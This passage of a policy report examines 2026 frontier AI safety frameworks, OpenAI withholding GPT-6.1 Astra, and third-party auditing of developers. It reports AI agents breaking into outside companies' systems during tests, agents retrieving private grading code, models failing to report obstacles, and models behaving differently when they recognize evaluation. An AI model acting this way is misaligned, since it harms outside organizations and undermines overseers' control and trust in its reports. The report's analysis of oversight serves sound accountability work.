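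Anthropic does not have to pause when it meets the threshold. It plans to research stronger security, keep central records of all critical AI development, have AI search those records for threats, test its models' alignment systematically, and submit its risk reports to outside review. The 2025 version of the policy required Anthropic, once it crossed a similar threshold, to have security strong enough to stop theft by states. Version 3.4 lists roughly that level of security only among its recommendations for the industry. The February revision therefore had a large effect within nine months.

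Anthropic must still delay a model in one case, when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer thinks its lead is significant. This clause will probably never apply, because OpenAI and Google are close behind.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether safeguards are adequate. If the company's case depends on the risks that competitors already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect Anthropic's public mission, must also approve. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust, and concludes that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises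 a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the power to pause a release would remain if Anthropic missed a revenue target.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence to the contrary. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI had expected to use the model in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex, the following month. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), the head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which covered whether a model stays within the scope a user has authorized and whether it reports accurately what it did.

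In September, OpenAI chose to hold the model back, although no American law required it to and competitors were ready to take its customers. This is the best evidence so far that a company's own tests can stop a release. Dario Amodei has described safety as depending partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

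OpenAI also had unusually strong reasons to be cautious. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and it was due to sign the White House accord the next day. Another break-in, by a model already known to have trouble staying within bounds, would have done it great damage in court and in Congress. The decision also cost less than a real pause would have, because OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

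OpenAI's published framework does not seem to explain the decision. The April 2025 version set thresholds for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra failed tests of its behavior. OpenAI therefore did more than it had promised. But a company can change an unpublished standard without outsiders noticing. According to OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6.2 Astra, the model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that reduced these omissions, and released the model. That may have been reasonable, but outsiders have no written standard to check it against.

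OpenAI's earlier record is mixed. Thomas points out that it had responded to competition by spending less time testing models before release. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies measure their risk against competitors in this way, they could weaken their standards together.

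### The break-ins of summer 2026

Within a few months, four developers acknowledged that their models had entered real organizations' systems during tests:

| Developer | What happened | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers and retrieved private grading code | OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and METR published an investigation in August |
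| Anthropic | Claude models broke into outside systems in four incidents | Anthropic disclosed them between July 30 and September 9 |
| Meta | A model broke into another company's systems | Meta confirmed it in August |
| Google | Gemini entered three companies' systems | Google confirmed it in September |

METR's investigation found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had joined the attack on Hugging Face. In September, Anthropic judged its own models' behavior misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic also took some of the blame because its staff had told the models they were in a simulation, although a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

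The frameworks address cybersecurity but did not cover these break-ins. Their cybersecurity thresholds mainly concern what a customer could do with a released model. Anthropic's policy does cover misaligned models used inside a company, but only where their sabotage could make a global catastrophe much more likely, and the break-ins fell far short of that. The frameworks also treat testing as a protection, but in this case the tests caused the harm.

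Months before the break-ins, Stelling and colleagues found weak protections against loss of control in every company's framework. Their ranking of the companies was less useful as a warning, because Anthropic scored highest and had four of the incidents. Cohere scored lowest and has reported none, but its models are less capable than Claude.

Companies reported most of the cases themselves, although British government testers reported a separate incident involving Claude. After OpenAI's case became public, other companies had a strong reason to go back through their test records, which probably explains why so many incidents came out within a few weeks. A developer that has reported no incidents may therefore not have checked its records.

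Anthropic disclosed its incidents faster than its policy required. Under version 3.4 of the policy, it generally reports changes and lapses in its safeguards in the next risk report, which can be six months away. State laws give developers days or hours to report a serious incident, but they define serious incidents by severe harm, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not qualify.

No framework set a penalty for what happened. Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of models tampering with an organization's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low" (SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026)). It also promised outside evaluators deeper access. OpenAI tightened its requirements and says the stricter requirements are slowing its releases. The more serious consequences came from governments, including California's suit against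 OpenAI and the European Commission's inquiries.

### What an outside auditor can check today

Outside auditors could settle many of these questions, but so far they have had limited access and few agreed tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a rigorous third-party check of a developer's safety and security claims and its practices, done with deep and secure access to private information. It recommends that audits cover the whole company, including models used only internally, because a model can cause harm without ever reaching customers. The summer's incidents, six months after the paper, are good examples.

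One proposal for auditing AI developers sets out four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, an auditor relies mostly on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines the whole organization, and at the highest, the auditor can rule out any significant deception by the company. Level 1 was the best that anyone was doing in January 2026. The proposal recommends it for frontier AI generally. For the leading developers, it recommends Level 2 as a near-term goal, which would give auditors more private information and rely less on the company's word. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so a foreign government or an investor cannot yet get proof that a developer is not hiding something important.

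The proposal has many supporters, including Yoshua Bengio and staff from METR, universities and insurers. Several of the organizations involved, such as METR and UL Solutions, already evaluate AI or would be well placed to sell audits. Even so, their description of current practice is more detailed than the companies' own, and it matches the terms of METR's recent reviews.

METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August report show how much depends on those terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the evaluators worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither. The evaluators made minor changes after Anthropic commented but kept all their conclusions. A review like this can find gaps in a company's reasoning but cannot show whether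 the report's factual claims are true.

In November METR had much more access, including to the private report and a large amount of other unpublished data. This seems to go beyond what Brundage and colleagues had described as normal in January. Anthropic could not remove METR's main conclusions about risk, and METR could disclose that there were redactions. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. That is a serious reason, since publishing the details could worsen the race it worries about. The redactions also leave readers relying on METR's judgment, and METR and Anthropic researchers were themselves uncertain how to interpret much of the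 evidence.

A confidential version for a government agency would solve part of this problem, because officials could check METR's reading without showing it to competitors. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must get an outside review when a model meets the automated research threshold and the public report leaves out so much that readers cannot judge the risk. Anthropic's chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can decide that a report leaves out that much. The trust can also request a review in any other case, though Anthropic may keep the result private. METR published both of its reviews before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

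The other difficulty is keeping evaluators independent. Developers usually agree on terms with them privately, and can influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the public sees. Payment card assessors worked for the merchants they judged, and the results were often poor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, follow standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between jobs at auditors and developers. They also propose experimenting with other ways of paying auditors.

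Even an honest and well-informed auditor lacks agreed tests for the most important questions. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, who can copy its model weights, whether its test computers are connected to the internet, and whether its classifiers are on. These checks could have caught Anthropic's 11-month lapse and the misconfiguration behind its break-ins. But an auditor cannot yet say with confidence that a model that passes a biological test is safe to release. Anthropic's own experts could not say so after a long laboratory trial.

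Models that recognize tests make this worse. Rost argues that when a model changes its behavior under evaluation, even full access to its weights and training records does not solve the problem. Audit results also go out of date quickly, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds and to withdraw it when those conditions change. They would combine periodic in-depth reviews with automatic monitoring and another review after any serious incident.

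One proposal to keep auditing from becoming a checkbox exercise is a nonprofit that would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The government would have final approval of the nonprofit's standards. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after Enron's auditor had approved the company's misleading accounts.
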